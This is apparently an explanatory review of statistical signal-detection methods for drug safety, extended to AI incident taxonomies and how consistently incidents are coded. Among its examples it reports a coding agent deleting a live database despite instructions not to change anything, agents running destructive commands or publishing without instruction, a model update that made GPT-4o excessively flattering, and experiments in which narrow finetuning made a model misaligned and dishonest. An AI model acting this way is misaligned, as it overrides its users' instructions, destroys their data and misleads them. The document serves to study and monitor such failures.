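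Borrowing performs better on average, but it makes false alarms more likely for harmless events grouped with harmful ones. It also makes an isolated harm easier to miss when related events show no signal, so the average improvement doesn't help patients with isolated reactions. Odani and colleagues' simulation of clinical trials produced both kinds of error.

The advantage disappears if harms don't cluster. If only five of the 50 harms were in raised branches, as random scattering would produce, borrowing would find about nine harms and the fixed bar about 16. With these bars, borrowing finds at least as many harms as the fixed bar only if 20 or more of the 50 are in raised branches.

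The example also assumes that the analyst knows which branches are raised. In practice, a few chance reports can make a harmless branch look raised, which lowers the threshold for flagging every leaf in it.

### How TreeScan searches the tree

The tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan, searches all levels of the hierarchy at once and controls the chance of any false alert. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues introduced it in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease, and later applied it to drug safety. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure's four steps.

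The program first lists the candidate "cuts". Each cut is either a single leaf or all the leaves under one parent, so cuts range from narrow events to broad body systems.

Second, it adds up the reports in each cut and calculates a log-likelihood ratio. This measures how much better the data fit if the cut has its own, higher reporting rate than if it has the same rate as the rest of the tree. With *O* and *E* for the observed and expected reports in the cut, and *C* for all the drug's reports:

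log-likelihood ratio = *O* ln(*O*/*E*) + (*C* − *O*) ln[(*C* − *O*)/(*C* − *E*)]

The score is zero if the cut's reporting rate is no higher than that of the rest of the tree.

Third, the program takes the highest score in the tree as its test statistic. The cut with this score is the most likely location of a real excess.

Fourth, it creates 9,999 random datasets with no real harms by distributing the drug's reports among the leaves according to how common each event is in the whole database. It finds the highest score in each random dataset and ranks the real score among them. If 49 of the random scores are higher, the real one ranks 50th of 10,000 and its p-value is 0.005. This p-value accounts for the number of cuts because every random dataset went through the same search.

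The log-likelihood ratio also offers a solution to the problem of choosing a level. The earlier examples of summing counts have these scores when the drug has 2,000 reports in total:

| Cut | Observed | Expected | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected event | 4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| The same event plus one unaffected neighbour | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One of three equally affected events | 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
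| All three affected events together | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The analyst doesn't have to choose between the leaf and the group in advance. The leaf has the higher score when the drug affects one event, and the group does when it affects all three.

But TreeScan corrects strictly for searching the tree. In a tree of 1,000 leaves that each expect 0.5 reports, about 83% of random datasets would contain at least one leaf with four or more reports. Four reports on one leaf would therefore raise an alert under the ordinary IC rule but not under TreeScan. A lone leaf would need about six, as under Bonferroni. TreeScan is much more useful when a drug quadruples the reporting of every event in a branch of ten leaves. The branch would have about 20 reports against an expected 5, enough for a clear alert, although a typical leaf would have only two.

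TreeScan adds up counts and tests the totals, but it does not shrink estimates. An alert for a branch therefore doesn't improve the estimate for a sparse leaf or identify which leaves caused it.

### TreeScan compared with other methods

Park and colleagues tested TreeScan on simulated reports for 300 events grouped into body systems. The results below come from datasets of 300,000 reports. The first column of figures comes from datasets with no real harms, and the others from datasets in which the drug affected 5% of the events. "Strong" harms multiplied reporting by 1.2 to 10, and "weak" harms by 1.2 to 4. The reporting odds ratio is a common measure of disproportionality that uses no shrinkage.

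| Method and alert rule | Any false alert when nothing is harmful | Sensitivity / precision, strong harms | Sensitivity / precision, weak harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio, lower limit above 1 | 100% | 73% / 39% | 51% / 26% |
| Gamma-Poisson shrinker, lower limit above 2 | 0% | 39% / 99.8% | 2% / 100% |
| Likelihood ratio test, one level at a time, p below 0.05 | 7% | 37% / 99% | 9% / 98% |
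| TreeScan, p below 0.05 | 5% | 39% / 99.7% | 10% / 98% |

Only TreeScan consistently kept the chance of a false alert close to the level the researchers had chosen. In doing so, it missed most of the harms, including nine in ten of the weak ones. Park and colleagues concluded that no method was best on every measure.

This simulation is a poor test of whether the tree helps, because the researchers placed the harmful events at random. Siblings of a harmful event were no more likely than other events to be harmful. This probably explains why TreeScan did only slightly better than the likelihood ratio test, which uses essentially the same statistic but examines each level separately.

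Brown and colleagues also ran TreeScan on the health plan data they had used to test the gamma-Poisson shrinker. TreeScan raised 71 alerts, including all 48 that the shrinker raised. The shrinker did not raise five of TreeScan's strongest alerts. These had between 67 and 187 diagnoses, but their ratios were only 1.4 to 1.9, and the lower limits of those ratios fell below the shrinker's alert threshold of 1.5.

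The count of 71 overstates the number of separate problems. The diabetes drug pioglitazone raised alerts for nervous system and sense organ disorders, eye disorders, cataract and glaucoma, but almost all the cases in the first two categories were cataract or glaucoma. The likely cause was diabetes itself, which damages the eyes. TreeScan's p-value accounts for chance and the size of the search, but not for differences between the people who take a drug and those who don't.

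*Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared alerts from Korean reports with the reactions listed on vaccine labels. Of 101 reported terms, the IC flagged 40, TreeScan 15 and the gamma-Poisson shrinker one. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 101 terms were on the labels. These included 13 of the 15 terms TreeScan flagged and 21 of the 40 the IC flagged. TreeScan had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but a method that never raised an alert would have scored 59%.

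Reports for a single drug leave most of the tree empty. Park and Jung (2022), in *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data*, found that between 75% and 100% of the events in the Korean database had no reports with a given drug. Standard TreeScan treats every zero as a chance result, so drug-event pairs that are impossible or go unreported can bias it. Their version estimates the share of these pairs, and it performed better in simulations where such pairs were common.

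Researchers have used TreeScan widely, but rarely with MedDRA. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 44 studies: 13 that developed the method and 31 that applied it. Sixteen of those 31 covered vaccines and ten covered drugs. Only one of the 44 studies used MedDRA, while most used diagnosis codes from hospital and insurance records.

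Eleven of the vaccine studies used a version of TreeScan that also searches for periods after vaccination in which an event is unusually common. It compares each person's risk at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Li and colleagues also describe a simulation study in which TreeScan raised too many false alarms in small samples because some events had a background count of zero, which is a serious limitation for sparse data.

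### Testing groups before individual events

Grouped false discovery rate methods use the tree to decide how strict each test should be. They build on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 40 events and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. It finds the largest p-value below its threshold, then flags that event and every event with a smaller p-value.

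Mehrotra and Heyse proposed a two-step version in 2004, in work with the statistician John Tukey, who named it "Double FDR". Mehrotra and Adewale improved it in *Flagging clinical adverse experiences* (2012). The first step gives each body system a p-value based on its strongest event and adjusts these values for the number of systems. The second step adjusts the p-values of individual events. The procedure flags an event only if both the event and its body system pass.

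Suppose the 40 events belong to eight body systems of five. One system has p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, and every p-value elsewhere is above 0.10. The one-step procedure flags only the first event, because the limit for the second is 0.0025. In the two-step procedure, the system passes the first step. The limits for its events are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, so the first three pass. If an event with a p-value of 0.02 were the strongest in another system, it would fail at the first step. As in partial pooling, an event benefits when others in its system are also raised, but these procedures only flag events and don't estimate effect sizes.

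Mehrotra and Adewale report that their procedure greatly reduced the false discovery rate, compared with no adjustment, while detecting almost as many real effects. Carragher also tested it, in the simulation described earlier for the Berrys' models. With 450 patients per group, the results were:

| Method | Real effects found (of 4,500) | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
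| No adjustment | 4,374 (97%) | 682 | 13% |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 (72%) | 12 | 0.4% |
| One-step Benjamini-Hochberg | 4,022 (89%) | 114 | 2.8% |
| Two-step, Mehrotra and Adewale | 4,317 (96%) | 72 | 1.6% |
| Berrys' model with point mass | 4,303 (96%) | 9 | 0.2% |
| Berrys' model without point mass | 4,492 (99.8%) | 582 | 11% |

The two-step procedure found 295 more real effects than the one-step procedure and raised 42 fewer false alerts. Both procedures start from the same p-values, so the difference comes from how they use the body systems. This is direct evidence that grouping can improve both measures at once. The Berrys' model with a point mass raised even fewer false alerts, but its 95% cut-off was arbitrary, and Carragher notes that other cut-offs would have given different results.

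The simulated harms were also unusually well suited to grouped methods, because none was isolated. Of the nine in each trial, seven made up an entire body system and the other two made up half of another. In trials with 1,100 patients per group, the one-step procedure missed only one of the 4,500 effects and the two-step procedure missed none. Grouping therefore had almost no room to improve detection, but it still cut false alerts from 132 to 67.

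### Looking again as reports arrive

All these false-alarm rates are for a single look at the data. Safety teams usually look every month or quarter, and each look gives a harmless event another chance to raise an alert.

Suppose a harmless leaf is expected to receive 0.5 reports per quarter, and an analyst checks its running total each quarter. At each look, the analyst uses the lowest bar that keeps the false-alarm rate for that look below 2.5%. The bars are three, four, five and six reports, with false-alarm rates between 1.4% and 1.9%. The chance of at least one false alert during the year is 4.0%, which is less than the sum of the four rates because the totals overlap, but more than double the rate for any one look. If the analyst kept checking indefinitely with the same 2.5% limit, every harmless leaf would eventually raise a false alert.

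Raising each threshold by one report would reduce the chance of a false alert during the year to 0.9%. But it would also reduce the chance of an alert in the first quarter from 32% to 14% if the drug quadrupled reporting of the event. Sequential methods are designed to manage this trade-off. Park and colleagues mention the sequential probability ratio test, which allows continuous monitoring, but its results depend heavily on the effect size the analyst specifies in advance. Li and colleagues found only one applied study that used a sequential version of TreeScan.

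De Abreu Nunes and colleagues reviewed 18 grouped methods for clinical trials. Six allow repeated analyses, and all six are Bayesian. Three of these six assume that events in one period are independent of those in the next. The grouped false discovery rate procedures are designed for a single analysis at the end of a trial, so running them every quarter would not keep the yearly share of false alerts within the chosen limit.

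Borrowing further complicates repeated monitoring because the siblings' reports also change. A leaf with two reports may raise no alert in one quarter because its bar is three. If its siblings receive more reports in the next quarter, the bar may fall to two, and the leaf will raise an alert without any new report of its own. A simulation of repeated monitoring therefore has to generate new reports for the whole branch and recalculate the borrowing at each look.

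## What taxonomies of AI failure exist, and how consistently are incidents coded?

Every method described so far needs reports that someone has already sorted into a tree. For medicines, that tree is MedDRA. People who track AI failures can choose from several much smaller schemes. Some sort incidents by the harm people suffered and others by the reason the system failed, so the scheme determines which incidents are grouped together.

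Researchers have tried several of these schemes on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. The database opened in November 2020. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

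### Sorting by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has the best-known scheme for classifying AI harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company; harm or potential harm to that entity; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link is direct only if the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour, so it isn't enough for the AI to be part of a machine that hurt someone.

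The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm includes psychological harm and unequal treatment. Each type has a list of suggested categories, and organisations can add their own. A separate field distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened.

Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. An outsider can verify a broken arm after the event, but may find no trace of the distress a violent video caused a child. One incident can involve both types. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, which is a tangible financial loss, and the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families, which is an intangible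 harm.

In 2021, CSET applied the first edition of its taxonomy to all of the roughly 100 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, as the database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* announced. For the second edition, CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since discontinued the work. Some categories are almost empty. The counts of unequal treatment in AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include 43 incidents involving race, 11 involving disability and one involving pregnancy or family status.

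The other main scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects descriptions of AI risks from published sources. Its domain taxonomy divides seven domains, such as "discrimination and toxicity" and "malicious actors", into 24 subdomains. That is only three or four subdomains per domain on average, too few to estimate reliably how much subdomains in the same domain differ.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) classes the domain taxonomy as a harm scheme. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) points out that it sorts types of risk and has no specific category for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. Mylius is right that the domains are mixed, because "Malicious actors" describes who was responsible, while "AI system safety, failures and limitations" describes what went wrong. Incidents in the same branch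 may therefore have little in common except how researchers discuss them.

### Sorting by cause

The MIT repository also has a causal taxonomy with three fields, which record whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each field has an "other" option, so there are 27 possible combinations, but no hierarchy. The timing field does little to distinguish incidents, because only 2% of those in the database fall before deployment, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*. About half of all incidents are intentional.

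Outsiders seldom know the technical reason for a failure. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, therefore let annotators make informed guesses, provided that they mark them as guesses. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy consists of three linked lists:

- what the system was for, such as translation
- how its developers built it, such as with a transformer neural network
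- the technical causes of the failure, such as distributional bias

Annotators can add new entries to any list, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor first applied the scheme to 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at that time. Slightly more than half of the labels were "potential". Incidents had an average of 3.8 failure causes, so most can't be filed under a single cause.

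The way annotators choose causes also makes pooling harder. They identify the system's goal, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use their labels to help infer the method and the cause. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a news story, but if an annotator gives a translation failure the same cause as earlier translation failures, the incidents will look alike partly because the annotator assumed they were. A model that borrows strength between them would then count the same assumption twice.

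CSET later produced a scheme for causes too. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) divided six mechanisms into two branches and checked them against 200 randomly chosen incidents. The intentional branch contains harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional branch contains AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system has bad effects in the setting where it is deployed.

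Several mechanisms can operate in one incident, and some are hard to tell apart from outside. To distinguish harm by design from integration harm, an analyst needs to know what the developers intended. Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That default is reasonable, but it means that most errors here will be intentional harms coded as unintentional.

### Agents and systems with several components

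Two schemes from 2026 cover newer kinds of AI system. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as web browsers and code editors. They began with 602 candidates from 17 types of source and merged 115 duplicates. Only 184 records describe actual harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported to vendors.

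The registry has separate fields rather than a hierarchy. One field has 12 options for the type of system involved. Another has eight options for how the incident began, although 113 records are coded "other". Kumar and colleagues also assign codes from a list of ten agent risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation. The 451 records within the list's scope average 2.1 codes each. The dominant code is listed first, somewhat like MedDRA's primary class, but the ten codes are not grouped into higher levels.

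Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, have the scheme closest to a small version of MedDRA. They studied 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Their tree has five categories, according to the part of the system where the failure began, and 23 failure modes beneath them. Each incident belongs to one category:

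| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Index drift (the search index no longer matches the rest of the system) |
| Generation | 31 | Hallucination (invented content) when the retrieved documents are poor |
| Tools | 29 | Delays that spread from one slow tool |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data changing type between components |

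The average failure mode has six or seven incidents. The most common, index drift, has 16.

A coder must trace a failure to its origin to assign the right category. In one case, a company's scheduled job changed the model that indexed its documents without changing the one that processed users' questions. The system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Someone who saw only the answers would probably call this a generation failure, but it began in retrieval. Paul and Nandy could make this distinction because they included only incidents with a documented analysis of the cause, which news stories rarely contain.

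### One incident with two sets of neighbours

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, even though users had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

The incident fits most naturally under financial loss, a tangible harm in CSET's harm framework, as does the Dutch benefits case. But a coder could instead classify it as intangible harm, alongside stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, because a database isn't a material object and the framework treats damage to intangible property as intangible harm.

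The deletion belongs, when grouped by cause, with failures in which an agent took a harmful action without an attacker's involvement. Such failures in the Agent Incident Registry include agents that ran other destructive commands and agents that published material without instruction. The deletion would be an AI failure in Hoffmann's scheme, perhaps combined with a failure of human oversight.

| | Category | Neighbours |
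|---|---|---|
| By harm | Financial loss | Families wrongly accused of benefit fraud |
| By cause | Harmful action by an agent, with no attacker | Agents that ran destructive commands or published without instruction |

If a monitoring team received a few more reports of deleted databases, it might reasonably worry about other destructive commands from the same agent, but it would have no reason to worry about benefit fraud models. The cause scheme therefore looks like a better basis for borrowing, if its sibling categories do behave alike. But the harm is usually easier to establish from a public report than the cause, so a company with access to its own logs is better able to use a cause scheme than an outside group working from news stories.

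MedDRA mostly sorts by what happened to the patient, so AI taxonomies that sort by harm resemble it more closely in that respect. But two financial losses may have nothing else in common, while two liver disorders may share a biological mechanism.

### How the schemes compare with MedDRA

Pooling requires a tree with several levels, clearly defined leaves and one main parent for each leaf. Someone must also control changes to the tree and apply it to the whole database. MedDRA meets all these requirements, although some of its groups mix medically different terms. Each AI scheme meets some of them.

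| Scheme | Levels | Categories | One main place per incident? | Real incidents coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA | 5 | 27 classes, 27,163 preferred terms | Yes, a primary class for each term | Whole databases of reports |
| CSET harm framework | 2 | 2 types, with adaptable categories | No | Nearly 300 |
| MIT domain taxonomy | 2 | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Yes, as MIT applies it | 1,600, by language model |
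| MIT causal taxonomy | 1 | 3 fields with 3 options each | One option per field | 1,600, by language model |
| GMF | 1 | 3 open lists | No | 41 at publication |
| CSET mechanisms | 2 | 2 branches, 6 mechanisms | Several can apply | 200 in the random check |
| Agent Incident Registry | 1 | Several fields, including 10 OWASP codes | A main OWASP code | 487 |
| Paul and Nandy | 2 | 5 categories, 23 modes | Yes | 150 |

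None of the AI schemes has more than two levels. With two levels, a model can share information between categories in the same branch and treat the branch averages as related. But it can't draw on closely related categories first and more distant ones afterwards, as BAHAMA does with MedDRA. Adding levels would not help much yet, because most of the lowest-level categories have only a handful of incidents.

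Leaf categories also need definitions that different coders can apply the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Taxonomy policy* calls for definitions clear enough to settle disputes and a manageable number of categories. GMF's open lists let annotators record new causes quickly, but two annotators can give the same cause different names. CSET's framework lets each organisation choose its own categories, so two teams using it may have different leaves.

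AI taxonomies also have weaker version control. The MIT domain taxonomy grew from 23 subdomains to 24. The harm scale that MIT uses alongside it grew from ten categories to 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Unless someone recodes the older incidents, those in a new category will appear to jump suddenly. In a more extreme example from Sidhu and colleagues, a taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would now class most incidents as "other". Frequent revision would avoid this but make years harder to compare.

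MedDRA's terms also change between versions, but a single organisation controls the changes. No organisation does this for AI failure taxonomies. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes, each of which remains the responsibility of its contributors.

Sidhu and colleagues find that no taxonomy has been applied "across the full database", and Krawczyk and colleagues add that most entries contain only basic details, such as the date and the company involved. This fairly describes the database's current human coding, but in April 2025 Mylius used a language model to classify all the incidents under both MIT taxonomies. The project continues as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. An analyst can therefore get a complete set of labels for pooling, if the model's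 labels are good enough.

Sidhu and colleagues don't regard the number of taxonomies as a fault, because classifying harms and classifying causes serve different purposes. A team could keep both kinds of scheme and choose one as the primary tree, much as MedDRA gives hepatitis B a primary class and a secondary one. It should choose before it sees which tree produces more alerts.

### How often do coders agree?

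There is little evidence on coding, even for MedDRA. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) searched three research databases and found 520 publications. Twelve sources met its criteria, and only one had measured disagreement between coders.

In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events (12%) but disagreed on only 13 (about 5%) at a higher level of the hierarchy. More than half of their disagreements were therefore between terms in the same higher-level group.

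Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the study grew to 1,640 events, medical reviewers judged about 10% of the codes inaccurate. Errors can also have serious consequences. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, some suicidal tendencies appeared under "emotional lability" and others under aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues think this miscoding was probably deliberate.

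The hierarchy also involves judgement. In an HIV trial, researchers changed 23% of MedDRA's primary classes when they chose the class most relevant to their study. Another comparison found that 38 of 436 lowest level terms (9%) had moved to a different preferred term or class after an update.

Published measurements for AI incidents are fewer and use much smaller samples. Two CSET annotators independently coded each incident for the second edition of the harm taxonomy, and colleagues reviewed their work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but could not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

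*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports how consistently coders applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of its authors tagged five incidents and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number that any of them used. The index averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. An index of 0.71 is about what two coders would score if they used seven different tags between them and shared five. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was lower, at around 0.55.

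The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. For ratings on an ordered scale, it gives a weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the European Union's AI Act. Both figures are low, but agreement on an incident's category matters more for pooling than agreement on its severity or legal risk level.

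The reviewers also classified the incidents by domain and subdomain, but ten incidents are too few to establish how often reviewers agree on these labels. If two reviewers agreed on seven of ten, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 35% to 93%.

The two reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The MIT team compared eight language models' classifications with these labels. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. The models that fell short of the human level on subdomains did so by about one incident. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the AI Act's risk levels less often than expected by chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classifications.

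These results are encouraging, but the study design favors the models in two ways. The team developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the improvement may not carry over to others. It also compared the models with the consensus, but the reviewers with each other. Suppose that the reviewers and a model are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the consensus is always right. The model would match the consensus on 80% of incidents, but the reviewers would match each other on only 64% to 68%, so the model would seem better than the reviewers despite being equally accurate.

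Models can be more consistent than people, and Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time. But a consistent model can repeat the same mistake on every similar incident. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and instructions. For an analyst, this would be like a new version of MedDRA, because the number of incidents in a category could change all at once. The date of the change and the old labels need to stay on record.

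The two schemes for newer systems provide little independent evidence of how consistently incidents are coded. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds in which the coders reconciled their differences. Kumar and colleagues report no figure, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels. In their data, about a third of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm, but that share ranged from 27% to 42% depending on how they assigned the records whose causal role was debatable.

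### What a coding error does to a pool

The effect of a coding error depends on whether the report goes to a sibling category or to another branch. Suppose a team uses Paul and Nandy's scheme to monitor one product and expects four reports in each of six categories. The product has a real problem with index drift, so correct coding would put 12 reports in that category and four in each of the others. The table shows what happens if the coder misplaces three of the 12.

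| Category | Correct coding | Three reports go to a sibling | Three reports go to another branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index drift | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Mismatch between questions and documents | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Poisoned context | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Retrieval total (expected 12) | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Hallucination from poor documents | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong output format | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety bypass | 4 | 4 | 4 |
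| Generation total (expected 12) | 12 | 12 | 15 |

When coders assign the reports to a sibling category, the retrieval branch's total stays at 20 and its observed-to-expected ratio at 1.67, so a model that borrows from the branch average still has the right average.

However, the error affects the estimated spread. With correct coding, the three retrieval ratios are 3, 1 and 1, with a variance of 1.33. Chance accounts for about 0.42 of this, so the true ratios seem to differ considerably. With three reports misplaced, the ratios are 2.25, 1.75 and 1, and their variance is only 0.40. This is slightly less than chance alone would produce, so the model would estimate that the true ratios are identical and switch to complete pooling, which would hide that the problem is specific to index drift.

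When the reports go to another branch, the average retrieval ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.42 and the average generation ratio rises from 1 to 1.25. Suppose each branch also has a rare category with one report against an expected 0.5, and the prior has the same strength as in the earlier example (*b* = 2). With correct coding, the estimates are 1.73 for the rare retrieval category and 1.2 for the rare generation category. The coding error lowers the first to 1.53 and raises the second to 1.4, even though neither rare category contains a misplaced report.

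The example assumes the expected counts are right. If the coder makes the same mistake for every product, the expected counts shift too, and the distortion is smaller. The distortion is largest when the mistake is more common for one product, perhaps because its reports contain less technical detail.

A good tree therefore puts the categories that coders confuse most often under the same parent. MedDRA seems to do this reasonably well, judging by the 260 trial events. The AI cause schemes may do worse. Index drift and hallucination are easy to confuse from outside, but Paul and Nandy's tree puts them in different branches. Hoffmann's scheme puts harm by design in the same branch as misuse but not integration harm, so confusing harm by design with integration harm moves the report to a different branch.

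### Matching the texts instead

Another option is to skip the categories and compare incident reports directly. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried this on 3,805 reports of 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide by hand whether a new report describes an incident already in the database, and the researchers wanted to automate the search for a match.

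A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each new report, the program ranks the existing incidents by how similar their embeddings are to the report's. In a test on 475 reports, the best model placed the right incident among the top three 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. With only the titles, the embedding model did so 77% of the time.

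The researchers also added the training reports in date order, as they would arrive in practice. The success rate was 92% after the first 571 reports, dipped to 88%, and then rose to 95% after all 2,855.

These are good results for finding reports of the same event, and a monitoring team could use the method to remove duplicates before counting. Otherwise, one widely reported accident could look like a cluster of separate failures when reports are pooled. The method does not need a fixed set of categories, so the team would also not have to choose between a harm tree and a cause tree.

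Matching two reports of the same event is much easier than matching reports of different events with the same cause. For example, two news stories describe a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. Both mention Amazon, New Jersey and the repellent, so a program can match them without any information about why the robot failed. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causes that the text does not describe.

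The GSK team's method for drug reactions also used similarity instead of fixed groups, but it compared terms in a medical dictionary and still counted the reports under each term. A team that compared whole incident reports would need to decide which reports to count together before it could calculate observed or expected numbers. It would also need to test the similarity scores on pairs of separate incidents that experts had judged to share a cause. Otherwise the program might match a report of the deleted Replit database with other news about Replit and miss a report of another company's agent deleting files for the same reason.

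## Do related AI failures rise and fall together?

Borrowing information between related failure categories assumes that their rates rise and fall together. If updates to a coding agent usually make file deletion and unauthorised publishing both more common or both less common, a rise in file deletion is a reason to take two reports of unauthorised publishing more seriously. If the two rates change independently, using one to estimate the other only adds error.

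### Testing whether branches matter

A team with counts from several versions of a model can test this assumption. For each category, it divides the observed-to-expected ratio under each version by the ratio under the previous version and takes the logarithm. It then correlates these changes across updates for every pair of categories. The tree is a sound basis for borrowing if the average correlation is clearly higher within branches than between them. To check whether chance explains the gap, the team can shuffle the categories among branches of the same sizes a few thousand times and count how often the gap is at least as large. The same test works across products or competing models.

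High correlations alone don't justify a tree, because a change shared by every category can also produce them. Suppose the change in each category is the sum of three independent parts: an overall part shared by every category, a branch part shared only within its branch, and a part of its own. The correlation between categories in different branches is then the overall part's share of the variance, and the correlation between categories in the same branch is the combined share of the overall and branch parts.

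| | Overall part | Branch part | Own part | Correlation within branches | Correlation between branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Product B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Product A's failures rise and fall together more closely than Product B's, but its tree adds very little over pooling all the categories in one group. Product B's tree is much more helpful.

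Sparse counts make the test harder because chance variation lowers the measured correlation. Suppose the true log changes have a variance of 0.1, so a typical change is around a third up or down. With 100 reports per category under each version, chance adds about 0.02 to that variance, and a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.5. With four reports, chance adds about 0.5, and the same correlation appears as 0.1. A team therefore has to run the test on its common categories and assume that the rare ones, which need the pooling, behave the same way.

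### One flaw, many failures

Many products run on the same few models, so one change by a developer can affect all of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training data, the standing instructions in the system prompt, and the code that connects a model to its tools. They stay the same wherever people use the agent, so they can produce entire classes of incidents. Contextual factors, such as a database that limits how often an agent can query it, affect only some deployments. Failures that share a system factor might therefore correlate strongly across versions, while failures that share a contextual factor might do so only within one product.

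Ezell and colleagues give two examples of system factors from 2025. In April, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. In May, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to mention alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In both cases one kind of failure spread across many conversations, whereas borrowing between categories requires one change to affect several kinds of failure.

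Experiments on emergent misalignment provide that evidence. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on narrow, flawed data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced this effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

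The researchers then tried to reverse the damage by steering the model towards honesty, which means adjusting its internal activity while it writes. The two methods they tried raised its honesty scores to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original level, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Correcting the dishonesty removed between 40% and 50% of the wider problem, so the failures were related but not the same.

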